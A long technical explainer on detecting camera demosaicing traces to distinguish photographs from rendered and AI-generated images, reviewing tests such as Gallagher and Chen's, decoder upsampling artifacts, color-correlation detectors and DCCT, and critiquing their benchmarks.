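In *Image Authentication by Detecting Traces of Demosaicing*, Gallagher and Chen (2008) test for the trace without estimating the rule. Their test uses only the difference in variance derived in the previous section. Lewis implements its main steps in a few lines of code in *Detection of colour filter array interpolated images*.

The test first applies the four-neighbor high-pass filter to the green channel. It then takes the absolute value of each output and averages along diagonals. Every diagonal of a Bayer green channel contains either only acquired pixels or only interpolated ones, so the averages should alternate between high and low. For diagonal d, with N_d pixels, the average is

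m(d) = (1/N_d) · Σ_x+y=d |output(x, y)|

For the small green channel in the previous section, the five diagonals of the 3×3 block of filter outputs average 0, 269, 0, 197 and 0. For Gaussian noise, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so m(d) measures the spread of the outputs. Because m(d) doesn't square the outputs, a few sharp edges distort it less than they would distort a variance.

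The last step measures how regular the alternation is. The test computes the spectrum M of the sequence m(d) and divides its strength at ω = π, the frequency of one cycle every two diagonals, by the median strength over all frequencies:

peak score = |M(π)| / median |M(ω)|

The numerator is the absolute value of the alternating sum m(0) − m(1) + m(2) − m(3) and so on. Suppose eight diagonals of a photograph average 5, 2, 6, 2, 5, 1, 6 and 1. The alternating sum is 16 and the median strength is 1.7, so the score is 9.4. A picture without the trace might give 4, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3. Its alternating sum is 2 and its median strength is 1.6, so the score is 1.2.

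Dividing by the median makes scores comparable across pictures. Doubling a picture's contrast, for example, doubles both numbers and leaves the score unchanged. The median is also little affected by isolated peaks elsewhere in the spectrum, such as those that JPEG compression can cause by processing the picture in blocks of 8×8 pixels.

In *CFA Interpolation Detection*, Świrski (2009) reported scores of 665, 107, 45 and 1.5 for four example images. Photographs can therefore score far above any reasonable threshold, but the margin grows with the picture's size because the true alternation adds up over all the diagonals while random fluctuations partly cancel out. With the always-horizontal Hamilton–Adams interpolation from the previous section, the averages along the diagonals differ by only 7%. In a 3,000×2,000-pixel picture containing only noise, that difference should still produce a score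 of several dozen. In a 64×64-pixel window, the expected score is only about 2, which is hard to tell from chance.

The test is quick and needs no starting guess. It doesn't recover the camera's interpolation weights, but Świrski points out that detection doesn't require them. It also depends on a fixed filter, and Bammey and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that comparing an image with one fixed algorithm, such as bilinear interpolation, works poorly when the camera's own algorithm is too different.

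### The test on photographs and renderings

Gallagher and Chen tested their score on 800 camera photographs and 800 computer-graphics images. With a threshold of 4.49, it classified 98.4% of them correctly, and the AUC on full-size images was 0.99.

An accuracy of 98.4% means about 26 errors among 1,600 images. The accuracy alone doesn't determine the false alarm rate, which is how often the test flags a genuine photograph. That rate would be about 3% if all the errors were on photographs and 0 if all were on renderings. The threshold of 4.49 is so exact that it was probably chosen as the best fit to these images. If so, the test would make somewhat more errors on new ones.

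The AUC fell to 0.71 on windows of 64×64 pixels. Recompressing the full images at JPEG quality 20, a very harsh setting, lowered it less, to 0.82, presumably because they still had enough pixels to reveal a weakened trace. A picture that is both small and heavily compressed lacks those extra pixels.

The images came from a collection that Ng, Chang and colleagues assembled and described in *Columbia Photographic Images and Photorealistic Computer Graphics Dataset* (2005). They took 800 renderings from about 40 websites for 3D artists, keeping only those that looked highly realistic. To avoid photographs passed off as renderings, they used only sites where artists gave their names and contact details. The camera photographs came from personal collections, including many they took themselves with a Canon 10D and a Nikon D70. The collection also has 800 photographs from Google's image search,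 as well as photographs of the renderings on a computer screen.

Gallagher and Chen left out the 800 web photographs because people had already resized many of them. Shrinking a picture combines each group of old pixels into a new one, which usually removes the alternation between acquired and interpolated pixels. A real photograph would then score like a rendering. Most pictures that a newsroom or a website has to check are closer to the web photographs than to untouched camera files, so the 98.4% may not apply to them.

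The Canon and Nikon photographs measure about 3,000×2,000 pixels, while the average of width and height is 660 pixels for the web photographs and 645 for the renderings. The test left out the web photographs, which would have been the fairest comparison for renderings that also came from websites. The results therefore show that the score separates original camera files from small pictures without demosaicing, but not that it separates photographs from synthetic images once both have circulated online.

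### Controlling one kind of error

A threshold chosen on one collection of images may not suit another, so the whole-image test of Bammey and colleagues uses a calculated probability instead. It also measures prediction errors, then tests whether the errors at the pixels that one CFA phase marks as acquired are larger than those under another phase. It compares every error in one group with every error in the other. If the errors are 5, 9 and 7 in the first group and 2, 6 and 1 in the second, the first group has the larger error in eight of the nine comparisons. Without demosaicing, each group should have the larger error in about half. The method calculates how likely such an uneven result would be by chance, multiplies that probability by the number of comparisons it makes between phases and channels, and accepts the trace only if the result is below 0.001. About one in 1,000 images without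 the trace should pass by chance.

To check this, Bammey and colleagues shrank 19 photographs by a factor of eight, which removed their traces, and added 80 images of pure noise. The method found no trace in any of them, either uncompressed or at any of eleven JPEG quality settings. When the researchers demosaiced the 19 shrunken photographs again with three algorithms, the method identified most of the CFA phases correctly at JPEG quality as low as 70, or in uncompressed crops as small as 32×32 pixels. These images had not gone through the rest of a camera's processing, so traces in real photographs are likely to be harder to detect.

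The guarantee limits how often the method finds a trace in a picture that has none, but not how often it misses the trace in a genuine photograph. An analyst who treats every picture without a significant result as synthetic therefore has no control over how often they mislabel genuine photographs. The calculation also doesn't account for enlarged pictures, which may give a significant result even if they were never demosaiced.

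### Renderings and learned generators

The synthetic images in Gallagher and Chen's test were made differently from today's. Programs such as Maya and 3ds Max calculate each pixel's color from a model of the objects, surfaces and lights in a scene. The artists in the collection of Ng and colleagues often simulated soft shadows and lens blur, but rendering doesn't require simulating a color filter array, and the programs don't learn from photographs how neighboring pixels should relate. Some artists did use photographs as surface textures, and 13 of the 800 images openly combined graphics with camera pictures. But wrapping a photograph around a 3D object stretches and resamples it, which disturbs its original grid.

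These images therefore almost inherently lacked the trace, unless someone added it on purpose, which Gallagher and Chen recognized as possible. Diffusion models, by contrast, are trained on photographs, so the threshold of 4.49 and the AUC of 0.99 cannot be assumed to hold for their output without a new test.

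## What image generators produce in place of the trace

A generator could reproduce the demosaicing trace only if its training images still contained the trace and its training rewarded copying a pattern that viewers can't see. A generator that never learns the trace may still produce a periodic pattern when it enlarges a picture, and an analyst could mistake that pattern for one left by a camera.

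### Obstacles to learning the trace

Most training images have probably lost the trace before a model is trained on them. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies two recent generators, DeCo and PixelGen, that output 512×512-pixel images. A 4,000×3,000-pixel photograph has to shrink almost sixfold to fit that format. Bammey and colleagues found no trace in photographs they had shrunk eightfold. Many web photographs have also been through JPEG compression.

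Even where the pattern survives, cropping makes it harder to learn. Shifting a crop one pixel to the right changes its CFA phase, so a model trained on random crops is exposed to all four phases about equally often. If the model averages over them, the pattern cancels out. To reproduce the trace, the model would have to use a single phase throughout each picture.

Latent models also discard fine detail when they compress a picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) isolated this loss by passing real images through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no diffusion step in between. The more fine detail an image had, the worse the reconstruction was, with a correlation of 0.94. The decoder redraws every pixel, so the loss also affects the parts of a photograph that the user didn't ask to change.

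Lin, Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of fine detail using the slope α of an image's spectrum, where the power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^α. A larger α means less fine detail. Real photographs have an α of about 2.19. Passing them through the encoder and decoder of PixArt-α, a latent model, raises α to 2.48 and removes about 37% of the power in the upper half of the frequency range.

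Training also tends to reward visible quality over exact statistics. Developers commonly train decoders with LPIPS, a measure that compares two pictures by the features a neural network extracts from them. In *CHROMA*, Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) tested how LPIPS responds when the relation between color channels changes. They added noise to the 1,000 camera photographs in RAISE-1k, giving each affected pixel the same noise value in red, green and blue in one version and three independent values in the other. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps, which is too little to see.

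Sotelo and colleagues varied the share of affected pixels and repeated the experiment in three other color spaces. Lab and YUV each separate brightness from two color values, while HSV uses hue, saturation and brightness. The researchers adjusted the noise to have the same strength after conversion back to RGB, but LPIPS scores still indicated the largest change for noise added in YUV. The scores for shared and independent noise differed clearly in YUV, less clearly in RGB and HSV, and hardly at all in Lab. A decoder trained with LPIPS may therefore get some relations between colors wrong with little penalty.

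The result applies only indirectly to demosaicing. The added noise was independent from pixel to pixel, so the experiment doesn't show how LPIPS would respond to a change at every second pixel. Decoders are usually also trained with other loss terms, such as the pixel-by-pixel difference, which would penalize such a change.

### How a generator could learn it anyway

A generator can learn any regularity that its training images retain, provided that its training penalizes leaving it out. Lin, Zhang and colleagues tried this with fine detail in general. They took finished generators and continued the training with a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator then learns to produce images that the discriminator accepts. The spectral slopes changed as follows:

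| Images | Output | α before | α after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 2.19 | – |
| DeCo | Pixels | 2.59 | 2.24 |
| SANA | Latent | 2.54 | 2.80 |
| PixArt-α | Latent | 2.72 | 2.86 |

When frequency rises tenfold, power falls by a factor of about 155 in real photographs and 389 in DeCo's original images. DeCo has no decoder, so latent compression cannot be the only reason generators produce too little detail. The extra training more than doubled the power of DeCo's images in the upper half of the frequency range and almost closed the gap with real photographs. It did not help the two latent models. Lin, Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to the decoder, which stayed fixed during training. In their tests, PixArt-α's decoder passed on changes in fine detail 3.5 to 11 times more weakly than a model that outputs pixels directly.

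An image can have a realistic amount of fine detail without having a demosaicing trace. The spectral slope comes from averages over rings of equal frequency, up to one cycle every two pixels, and the green channel's chessboard pattern lies outside those rings, in the corner of the spectrum. The main version of the discriminator also resized every image from 512 to 504 pixels before judging it, which disrupts a pattern that repeats every two pixels. But a developer could train a pixel model on untouched crops of camera files with a discriminator that doesn't resize them. The training images would then contain the trace, and the discriminator could penalize generated images that lack it.

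### Patterns from the decoder's enlargement steps

The last of a decoder's doubling steps matters most here, because the smaller grids inside the network cannot hold the highest frequencies of the final picture. *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021) therefore concentrates on this step.

One way to double a row of values z(n) is to insert a zero after each of them. The spectrum of the longer row is

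X(ω) = Σ_n z(n) · e^(−iω·2n) = Z(2ω)

where Z is the spectrum of the original row. A spectrum of this kind repeats every 2π, so

X(π) = Z(2π) = Z(0)

Z(0), the sum of all the values, is proportional to the row's average brightness. It is usually the strongest component of a picture, and inserting zeros copies it to ω = π. For example, a flat row of 100, 100, 100 becomes 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0. *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation* (2022) reports the same repetition in the internal layers of decoder networks.

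The decoder then fills the gaps with a learned kernel h, an operation known as transposed convolution. This multiplies the spectrum by the kernel's own spectrum, H:

X(π) = H(π) · Z(0), with H(π) = Σ_n (−1)^n · h_n

H(π) is the sum of the kernel's weights at even positions minus the sum at odd positions. For the weights ½, 1, ½, both sums are 1, so H(π) is 0 and the alternation disappears. But training doesn't guarantee that the sums match. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) makes this point about generative adversarial networks, many of which leave a visible checkerboard.

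A small mismatch can be enough to imitate a camera. Suppose the learned weights are 0.495, 1.01 and 0.495. A flat row of 100 then becomes 101, 99, 101, 99. If the decoder applies the same kernel along rows and columns, a flat gray area becomes, after rounding,

```
102  100  102  100
100   98  100   98
102  100  102  100
100   98  100   98
```

The four-neighbor filter in Gallagher and Chen's test gives −8 wherever the value is 102, 8 where it is 98 and 0 where it is 100. Every diagonal contains either only 102s and 98s or only 100s. The averages of the absolute values are therefore 8, 0, 8, 0 and so on, the alternation that the test takes as the mark of a camera. (A plain chessboard of 101 and 99 would not fool it. The filter gives −8 or 8 at every pixel there, and the test ignores the sign.)

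Newer generators often enlarge the grid first, for example by repeating each value, and then apply an ordinary convolution instead of a transposed one. According to *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution* (2024), recent generators use this design to prevent checkerboards. Repeating values keeps a flat area flat, and the convolution cannot add an alternating pattern to it.

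The variance can still alternate, however. For example, the row 10, 20, 40 becomes 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40 when each value appears twice. If the next kernel averages each pixel with its left neighbor, the result from the second pixel onward is 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. Every second pixel is an original value, and the rest are averages. Duplicating and averaging in both directions produces the same arrangement as the red channel under bilinear demosaicing, with one original value in each 2×2 tile. The earlier calculation gave filter variances of 5σ² at original values, 3σ²/4 halfway between two of them, and 0 in the middle of four.

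Half of the diagonals contain the original values and the midpoints of four, so the average spread there is (√5 + 0)/2 = 1.12σ. On the other diagonals, it is √(3/4) = 0.87σ. The test's averages therefore alternate by about 29%, much more than the 7% difference in a real camera's green channel when Hamilton–Adams interpolation is always horizontal. The kernel in this example is very lopsided, and one that weighs left and right equally would treat both positions alike and leave no alternation.

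Actual decoders combine many kernels with nonlinear steps, so they rarely follow either example exactly. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable AI-generated Image Detection Based on Fractal Self-similarity in the Spectrum*, extend the argument to nonlinear steps. Their theorem covers any step that enlarges a grid and processes a given structure the same way wherever it appears. The output spectrum of such a step is always a function of repeated copies of the input spectrum, with four copies when the grid doubles in width and height. The strength of each copy depends on the generator. A detector that looks for relations between the copies, rather than for a peak of fixed height, averaged 93.93% accuracy on 16 generators. Xiao and colleagues note that many generators based on transformers, a newer network design, also use a decoder with such steps.

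The theorem allows energy at ω = π but doesn't give the amount, which depends partly on the type of enlargement the decoder uses. In experiments with single enlargement steps, *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) found that transposed convolution adds a lot of high-frequency noise, while interpolation followed by convolution leaves too little high-frequency content.

An analyst who finds a peak can check whether it fits a Bayer pattern. Doubling an image in software produces extra peaks in Popescu and Farid's green map, and such peaks could also reveal a decoder's doubling. The analyst can also check whether the original red and blue values sit at opposite corners of the tile, since nothing requires a decoder to put them there. Gallagher and Chen's test uses only diagonal averages of green, so it can't detect either difference.

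### Looking for the camera's peak in generated images

Wong and Ng (2023), in *Local Statistics for Generative Image Detection*, applied a variant of this test to diffusion images. After the high-pass filter, they took the difference between neighboring pixels along each diagonal, averaged the absolute values and computed the spectrum of the averages. They did this in both diagonal directions. Both spectra of a randomly chosen camera photograph had distinct peaks at ω = π, while those of a randomly chosen picture from DiffusionDB, a collection of Stable Diffusion images, had none.

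This is direct evidence that a generator can omit the trace and that its decoder does not necessarily leave a false one. But the evidence is a single pair of images, and Stable Diffusion's decoder may differ from the decoders of 2025 and 2026 in the properties that determine whether a peak appears. The rate of false peaks therefore has to be measured separately for each decoder.

Wong and Ng also trained a classifier on 100 photographs from RAISE-1k and 100 images from DiffusionDB, and tested it on 900 more of each. It reached an AUC of 0.995 on crops of 1,024×1,024 pixels, but only 0.835 when they resized the images. These figures don't measure the peak alone, because the classifier also used the variance in blocks of 10×10 pixels and the correlation of those variances between colors.

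The results on compressed images suggest that much of the classifier's performance came from the other two measurements. On 256×256-pixel crops, most of them compressed, the AUC was 0.903 at JPEG quality 95 and 0.921 at quality 20. If the classifier had relied mainly on the demosaicing trace, harsher compression should have lowered its score, as it did in Gallagher and Chen's test. Also, a 10×10-pixel block contains every position in the Bayer tile equally often, so its variance doesn't show whether acquired and interpolated pixels differ.

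### Correlations between color channels

Sotelo and colleagues looked for camera traces in the correlations between color channels. For each pixel, they calculated the correlation between two channels over the 49 positions in the surrounding 7×7 window. The three pairs of channels give three correlation maps per picture. The correlation is near 1 across the edge of a gray wall, and negative between red and green where a red flower meets green leaves.

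They compared the maps of the RAISE-1k photographs with those of images from five generators: DALL-E, GLIDE, Midjourney v5, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The generated images came from Synthbuster, a collection whose creators matched its subjects to those of the RAISE-1k photographs. This reduces the chance that a difference between the maps comes from subject matter, such as one set having more forests.

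In RGB and HSV, the distributions of correlation values largely overlapped, and most of the differences were in the tails. In Lab, the generators separated more clearly, especially in the pairs that included lightness. Sotelo and colleagues also calculated Wasserstein distances, which measure how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. The distances were larger in RGB and Lab than in HSV and YUV, but some of the largest in RGB were between two generators, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The correlations therefore carry information about which generator made an image, as well as whether the image is a photograph.

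To test whether the maps help in practice, Sotelo and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-50, with and without them. They trained one version on 10,000 images from a single generator, Latent Diffusion, and the other on those images plus about 6,000 from several other generators. The table gives the average AUC over 18 generators.

| Input | Trained on one generator | Trained on several |
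|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0.766 | 0.832 |
| Picture and RGB maps | 0.566 | 0.828 |
| Picture and Lab maps | 0.739 | 0.856 |
| Picture and both sets of maps | 0.727 | 0.818 |

The 0.818 is doubtful. For four generators, the published results repeat those of single-generator training digit for digit, which is probably a copying error.

Sotelo and colleagues conclude that Lab maps add useful evidence, but their results support this only modestly. When the detector was trained on images from one generator, adding the maps improved results on 10 of the 18 generators but lowered the average. When it was trained on images from several, the maps raised the average by 0.024. A detector by Cozzolino and colleagues that uses features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, averaged 0.900 on the same test. Adding only the RGB maps, which are closest to the correlations that demosaicing creates,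 to the picture never raised the average.

With Lab maps and several training generators, the AUC was 0.038 on Adobe Firefly and 0.202 on DALL-E 3. When comparing a photograph with a Firefly image, the detector nearly always rated the photograph as more likely to be generated. Sotelo and colleagues suggest that images from such commercial systems may have color correlations closer to those of real photographs. That alone would bring the AUC toward 0.5 rather than 0, so the detector must have learned a cue that separates Firefly images from photographs but with the labels reversed. They also suspect a mismatch between the training and test images, which fits the DALL-E 3 result better because the training set included 1,000 DALL-E 3 images made for a different set of photographs.

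### Color distributions

A simpler method measures how evenly an image uses the available color values, without considering the relations between channels. Jia, Huang and colleagues found in *Secret Lies in Color* (2025) that generated images concentrate on fewer values than photographs do. To build a detector from this, they add random noise to an image, round each channel to 16 levels, repeat this hundreds of times and average the results. They then subtract the average from the original.

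Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the nearest levels are 96 and 112. Without noise, it always rounds to 96. With noise, some copies round to 112, which brings the average closer to 100. For a value x, the remaining error is roughly

k · sin(2πx/16)

where k depends on the noise. If an image uses all values evenly, the positive and negative errors cancel. If its values crowd together, they usually don't, although an image with equal numbers of 100s and 108s would also cancel. The detector avoids this problem by examining the error at each pixel instead of only the total.

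On GenImage, a collection covering eight generators, the detector was 89.1% accurate using the color errors alone, 95.3% using the picture alone, and 96.2% using both. When trained on photographs and tested on artworks, it was 59.3% accurate using the color errors alone, not far above chance, and 66.5% using both.

Jia and colleagues attribute the smoother colors of photographs to white balance, color conversion and the tone curve. They don't include demosaicing, and a follow-up study supports leaving it out. *CoDA* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised detector on 62 kinds of images, with newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. Using color errors alone, the detector correctly classified 80.1% of photographic images and 81.7% of images from games. Software renders game images without a sensor or color filters, so whatever distinguishes them from generated ones cannot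 be a demosaicing trace. On sketches, which contain little color, accuracy fell to 49.4%. Jia and colleagues therefore say that the camera explanation applies most directly to photographs, and they describe the color cue as a broader empirical signal for other images.

Color statistics differ from the demosaicing trace. Removing one column of pixels from the left edge of a photograph changes the CFA phase but leaves the color histogram and the overall distribution of 7×7 correlations practically the same. These measurements pool all positions in the Bayer tile, so they reflect the scene, the lighting and the processing. They may help identify generated images, but they don't establish whether a camera interpolated the pixels.

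Some correlations that demosaicing causes can also arise without it. *TM-BSN* (2026), a method for removing noise, uses the fact that demosaicing makes the noise at a pixel resemble the noise in a diamond-shaped neighborhood around it. This correlation depends on the distance between two pixels. Ordinary smoothing also makes nearby noise more alike, and a generator could learn to imitate the diamond without reproducing any 2×2 grid. Only a correlation that differs between positions in the 2×2 tile would point to demosaicing.

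## Detectors trained to predict a camera's missing colors

Unlike the color measurements in the previous section, a detector from January 2026 uses each pixel's position in the Bayer tile. In Demosaicing-guided Color Correlation Training (DCCT), Zhong and colleagues lay a Bayer pattern over a finished picture, hide two of the three color values at each pixel, and train a neural network to predict them from the remaining values. A camera solves almost the same problem when it demosaics. If generators don't reproduce the traces of demosaicing, a network trained on photographs should predict the colors of generated images less accurately.

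### Hiding two colors at every pixel

In each 2×2 tile, the mask keeps red at one pixel, green at two and blue at the fourth. The kept values form a single-channel image, x, and the hidden values form the target, y. For example, if a pixel has values of 90 for red, 121 for green and 60 for blue, and the mask keeps green, then x receives 121 and y receives 90 and 60.

The image x looks like a raw mosaic, but the color matrix, the tone curve and compression have changed its values, and the mask may not line up with the camera's filters. Training uses random crops of 64×64 pixels, so even in an untouched camera file, the mask would match the CFA phase of only about a quarter of the crops.

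Both x and y then go through 30 high-pass filters that Fridrich and Kodovský developed to find messages hidden in pictures. They come from seven basic patterns, most of them rotated to several directions. The simplest subtracts a pixel from its neighbor. Another takes the second difference, so the row 102, 107, 106 gives 102 − 2 · 107 + 106 = −6. Most outputs are near zero, but edges produce a few very large ones, so Zhong and colleagues replace anything above 7 with 7 and anything below −7 with −7.

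High-pass filtering normally removes flat color, but it can't here because the mosaic turns color into fine detail. In a flat area with the values 120 in red, 110 in green and 100 in blue, x alternates along each row between green and one of the other two colors. The simplest filter therefore gives 10 or −10, which the cutoff limits to 7 or −7. In a flat gray area, the filter gives 0, so the network receives information about how colorful an area is. Jia and colleagues showed with their color detector that such information can help identify generated images without any demosaicing trace.

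### Predicting a range of values

The visible color at a pixel doesn't fully determine the hidden ones. DCCT therefore uses a U-Net, a common type of network for image-to-image tasks, to estimate how likely each possible value is:

p_θ(y′ | x′) = Σ_k w_k(x′) · logistic(y′ | μ_k(x′), s_k(x′))

The primes mark the filtered images, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Each logistic component is a bell-shaped curve with center μ_k and width s_k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. DCCT uses ten components, so the prediction can have several peaks. The probability of a whole number y under one component is the area under its curve between y − ½ and y + ½:

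logistic(y | μ, s) = σ((y + ½ − μ)/s) − σ((y − ½ − μ)/s), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p over the training images:

ℓ(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y′ | x′)]

Suppose the network gives 70% of the weight to a narrow curve centered at 0 (s = 0.5) and 30% to a wider one centered at 4 (s = 1). The value 0 then has a probability of 0.33, the value 4 has 0.07, and the value −4 has 0.0007. The loss is 1.1 if the hidden value is 0, 2.6 if it is 4, and 7.3 if it is −4, so the loss is high when the network assigns a very low probability to the correct value.

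### From predictions to a verdict

Zhong and colleagues train one such network on photographs and another on generated images. They then freeze both, so that later training cannot change them. Each network receives x′, and a small classifier learns to distinguish photographs from generated images using both networks' predictions. To judge a new picture, DCCT averages the classifier's scores over 16 random crops.

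The classifier never receives the hidden colors, so it can't measure how accurate the predictions are, and replacing all the hidden values in a crop with random numbers wouldn't change that crop's score. It has to rely on differences in x′ that the two networks bring out. These can include color correlations, because neighboring pixels in x hold different colors.

Combining features from both networks gives an average accuracy of 97.27% on the main benchmark, compared with 95.48% for the photograph network alone and 92.23% for the other network alone. When Zhong and colleagues also updated the two networks in the last training stage, accuracy fell to 93.45%, perhaps because the detector then adapted too closely to the generator used in training.

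### Accuracy on unfamiliar generators

The main benchmark is GenImage, the eight-generator collection on which Jia and colleagues also tested their detector. Zhong and colleagues trained DCCT on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled web pictures, then tested it on all eight generators. The table gives the accuracy in percent for DCCT, for a version of it trained only on photographs, and for Effort, the best competing detector, which adapts a large pretrained image model.

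| Generator | Effort | DCCT | DCCT, photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 82.40 | 95.61 | 95.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.80 | 99.53 | 84.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.80 | 99.48 | 83.99 |
| ADM | 78.70 | 94.02 | 81.65 |
| GLIDE | 93.30 | 98.31 | 93.19 |
| Wukong | 97.40 | 99.51 | 86.89 |
| VQDM | 91.70 | 98.88 | 87.37 |
| BigGAN | 77.60 | 92.84 | 94.48 |

The published averages are 97.25% for DCCT and 91.10% for Effort. But Effort's eight scores average 90.09%, so DCCT leads by about 7 points rather than 6. Most of the lead comes from Midjourney, ADM and BigGAN, whose images differ most from the training images in how they were made or in size. Several older detectors score about 50% on BigGAN, which means they classify nearly all of its images as photographs.

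DCCT also averaged 98.79% on seven generators outside GenImage, including FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and Qwen-Image, compared with 92.67% for Effort. Three of the seven are generative adversarial networks from 2022 and 2023, so not all of them are newer than the GenImage models. One older detector scored 21.5% on one of the sets, well below the 50% it would get on a balanced test by calling everything a photograph, so this test apparently contained only generated images. The 98.79% is therefore probably a detection rate and does not measure false alarms.

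*DRCT* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other large benchmark, DRCT-2M. Its generated images come from 16 variants of Stable Diffusion and related models, and its photographs come from MSCOCO, another collection of web pictures. DCCT scored at least 99.14% on 13 of the variants, but Effort's average was slightly higher, at 99.78% against DCCT's 99.59%.

DCCT scores exactly 99.70% on nine of the 13 variants, probably because it detected every generated image and misclassified the same few photographs each time. If so, its false alarm rate is 0.6%, since half of the test images are photographs. That is very low, but DCCT was trained on photographs from the same collection.

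### Training on photographs alone

DCCT's one-class version is a more direct test of the idea, because it compares the prediction with the hidden colors. It uses only the photograph network. A large loss by itself proves little, since the colors of grass are harder to predict than those of a wall in any picture. The method therefore subtracts the loss that the network expects on average, known as the entropy H, and averages the difference over all pixels:

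D = average of (−log p_θ(y′ | x′) − H)

If the network assigns equal probability to four values, the expected loss is 1.39. Any of the four produces exactly that loss, so the difference D is 0. If it instead assigns one value a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the expected loss is only 0.17. When one of the unlikely values turns up, the actual loss is 4.61 and D is 4.44. A high D therefore means that the network made a confident prediction that was wrong.

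Zhong and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training photographs' scores, so the test wrongly flags 5% of those photographs. Its average accuracy on GenImage was 88.36%. If the false alarm rate was also 5% on the test photographs, the test caught about 82% of the generated images, with rates from 68% for ADM to 95% for Midjourney. The network's training included no generated images, so it can't have learned the quirks of a particular generator. But it may flag a picture for any difference from its training photographs, including file format.

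### Photographs that a decoder has redrawn

DCCT nearly fails on the remaining three variants in DRCT-2M, with accuracies of 54.10%, 54.51% and 54.95%. These variants contain diffusion-reconstructed images, which look almost identical to real photographs. At a false alarm rate of 0.6%, these accuracies mean that DCCT caught only about one in ten of the reconstructed images.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the images themselves, stating that a generator made only a small region of each one and left most of the photograph's pixels unaltered. Chen and colleagues describe a different procedure. They gave a whole MSCOCO photograph to a Stable Diffusion inpainting model, which normally fills in a marked area, with an empty prompt and a mask of zeros that marked no area. The model encoded the photograph, added noise and removed it in 50 steps, and its decoder then redrew every pixel. Chen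 and colleagues also state that they tested only globally generated images and left locally generated regions for later work.

This makes the result much harder to reconcile with the camera explanation. If DCCT recognized generated images by their missing demosaicing trace, it should flag a picture whose pixels all come from a decoder. Perhaps the decoder copies the relevant color correlations from the photograph, which would mean that generators can reproduce them. Or perhaps DCCT relies on other properties, such as typical colors or textures, that a reconstruction keeps from the original.

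The images can be detected. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on photographs, generated images and reconstructions of both, and it scored 93.91%, 99.87% and 90.39% on the same three sets. Effort scored exactly 50% on each, so DCCT is not the only detector that fails on them. *Layer Consistency Matters* (2026), which presents another detector, leaves the three sets out to focus on "standard global synthesis". But these images are also global synthesis, because a decoder produced each one in full, and leaving them out hides a weakness that many detectors share.

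### The mathematical argument

Zhong and colleagues support DCCT with a proposition about the hidden colors. For a given x′, let p and q be the distributions of y′ in photographs and in generated images, respectively. According to the proposition, the Wasserstein distance between p and q is at least a positive constant δ whenever x′ contains enough detail at the frequencies where aliases appear.

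Their derivation, which they call heuristic, begins with the fact that two distributions are at least as far apart as their means. They then assume that small patches follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes the mean of y′ a linear function of x′. This function is T_CFA · x′ for photographs and approximately T_Gen · x′ for generated images, where each T is a matrix. Finally, they assume that at every alias frequency the two matrices differ by at least some amount γ in every direction. The result is

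W(p, q) ≥ γ · √(c/N) = δ

where c is the energy of x′ at those frequencies and N is the number of samples.

In one dimension, suppose a pixel has a green detail of 5. If red detail averages 0.9 times the green in photographs and 0.8 times in generated images, the means are 4.5 and 4.0, and the distributions are at least 0.5 apart. If the generator learns the factor 0.9, the means coincide and the bound drops to zero. The proposition therefore assumes, rather than proves, that generators fail to copy a camera's color correlations, and calculates a minimum gap from that assumption.

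The assumption is also stronger than the wording of the proposition, which requires only that the generator copies the correlations imperfectly. An imperfect generator could match the camera for vertical detail but not for horizontal detail. Pictures with only vertical detail would then show no gap, and γ would be 0. The derivation also doesn't give a value for γ or show that it is similar for different generators, so a gap could exist and still be too small to measure in one picture.

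Even if the assumption is true, the proposition wouldn't explain the 97.25%, because it concerns the hidden colors and DCCT's main classifier receives only x′. Only the one-class score measures the relation that the proposition describes. Support for the argument therefore has to come from the experiments, and their value depends on the photographs used in them.

### Resized photographs and mismatched files

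Few of the photographs in these benchmarks can still have an intact demosaicing trace. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet pictures in GenImage typically measure around 450×450 pixels. Even a 2-megapixel camera produces pictures about 1,600 pixels wide, so most of these photographs must have been shrunk at least threefold unless they were cropped, and those from a 12-megapixel camera about eightfold, which was enough to erase the trace in Bammey and colleagues' tests. MSCOCO's photographs come from Flickr and are mostly 640 pixels on the longer side. The photographs in DCCT's training set, from both collections, therefore probably contained little of the 2×2 pattern that gave the method its name.

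GenImage's photographs also differ from its generated images in file format and size. The photographs are JPEG files, most of them at quality 96, while the generated images are PNG files, which are compressed without loss. The photographs come in many sizes, but the generated images come in only four, from 128×128 pixels for BigGAN to 1,024×1,024 for Midjourney.

Grommelt and colleagues showed that an ordinary detector learns these differences. They trained ResNet-50 networks on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images at JPEG quality 95, which is hardly visible. Average accuracy was only 53.91%, because the detectors mistook most of the generated images for photographs. Compression might have destroyed real traces of generation, so the researchers also tested the Midjourney-trained detector on uncompressed photographs of faces. The table shows how often it recognized them as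 photographs.

| Format of the face photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

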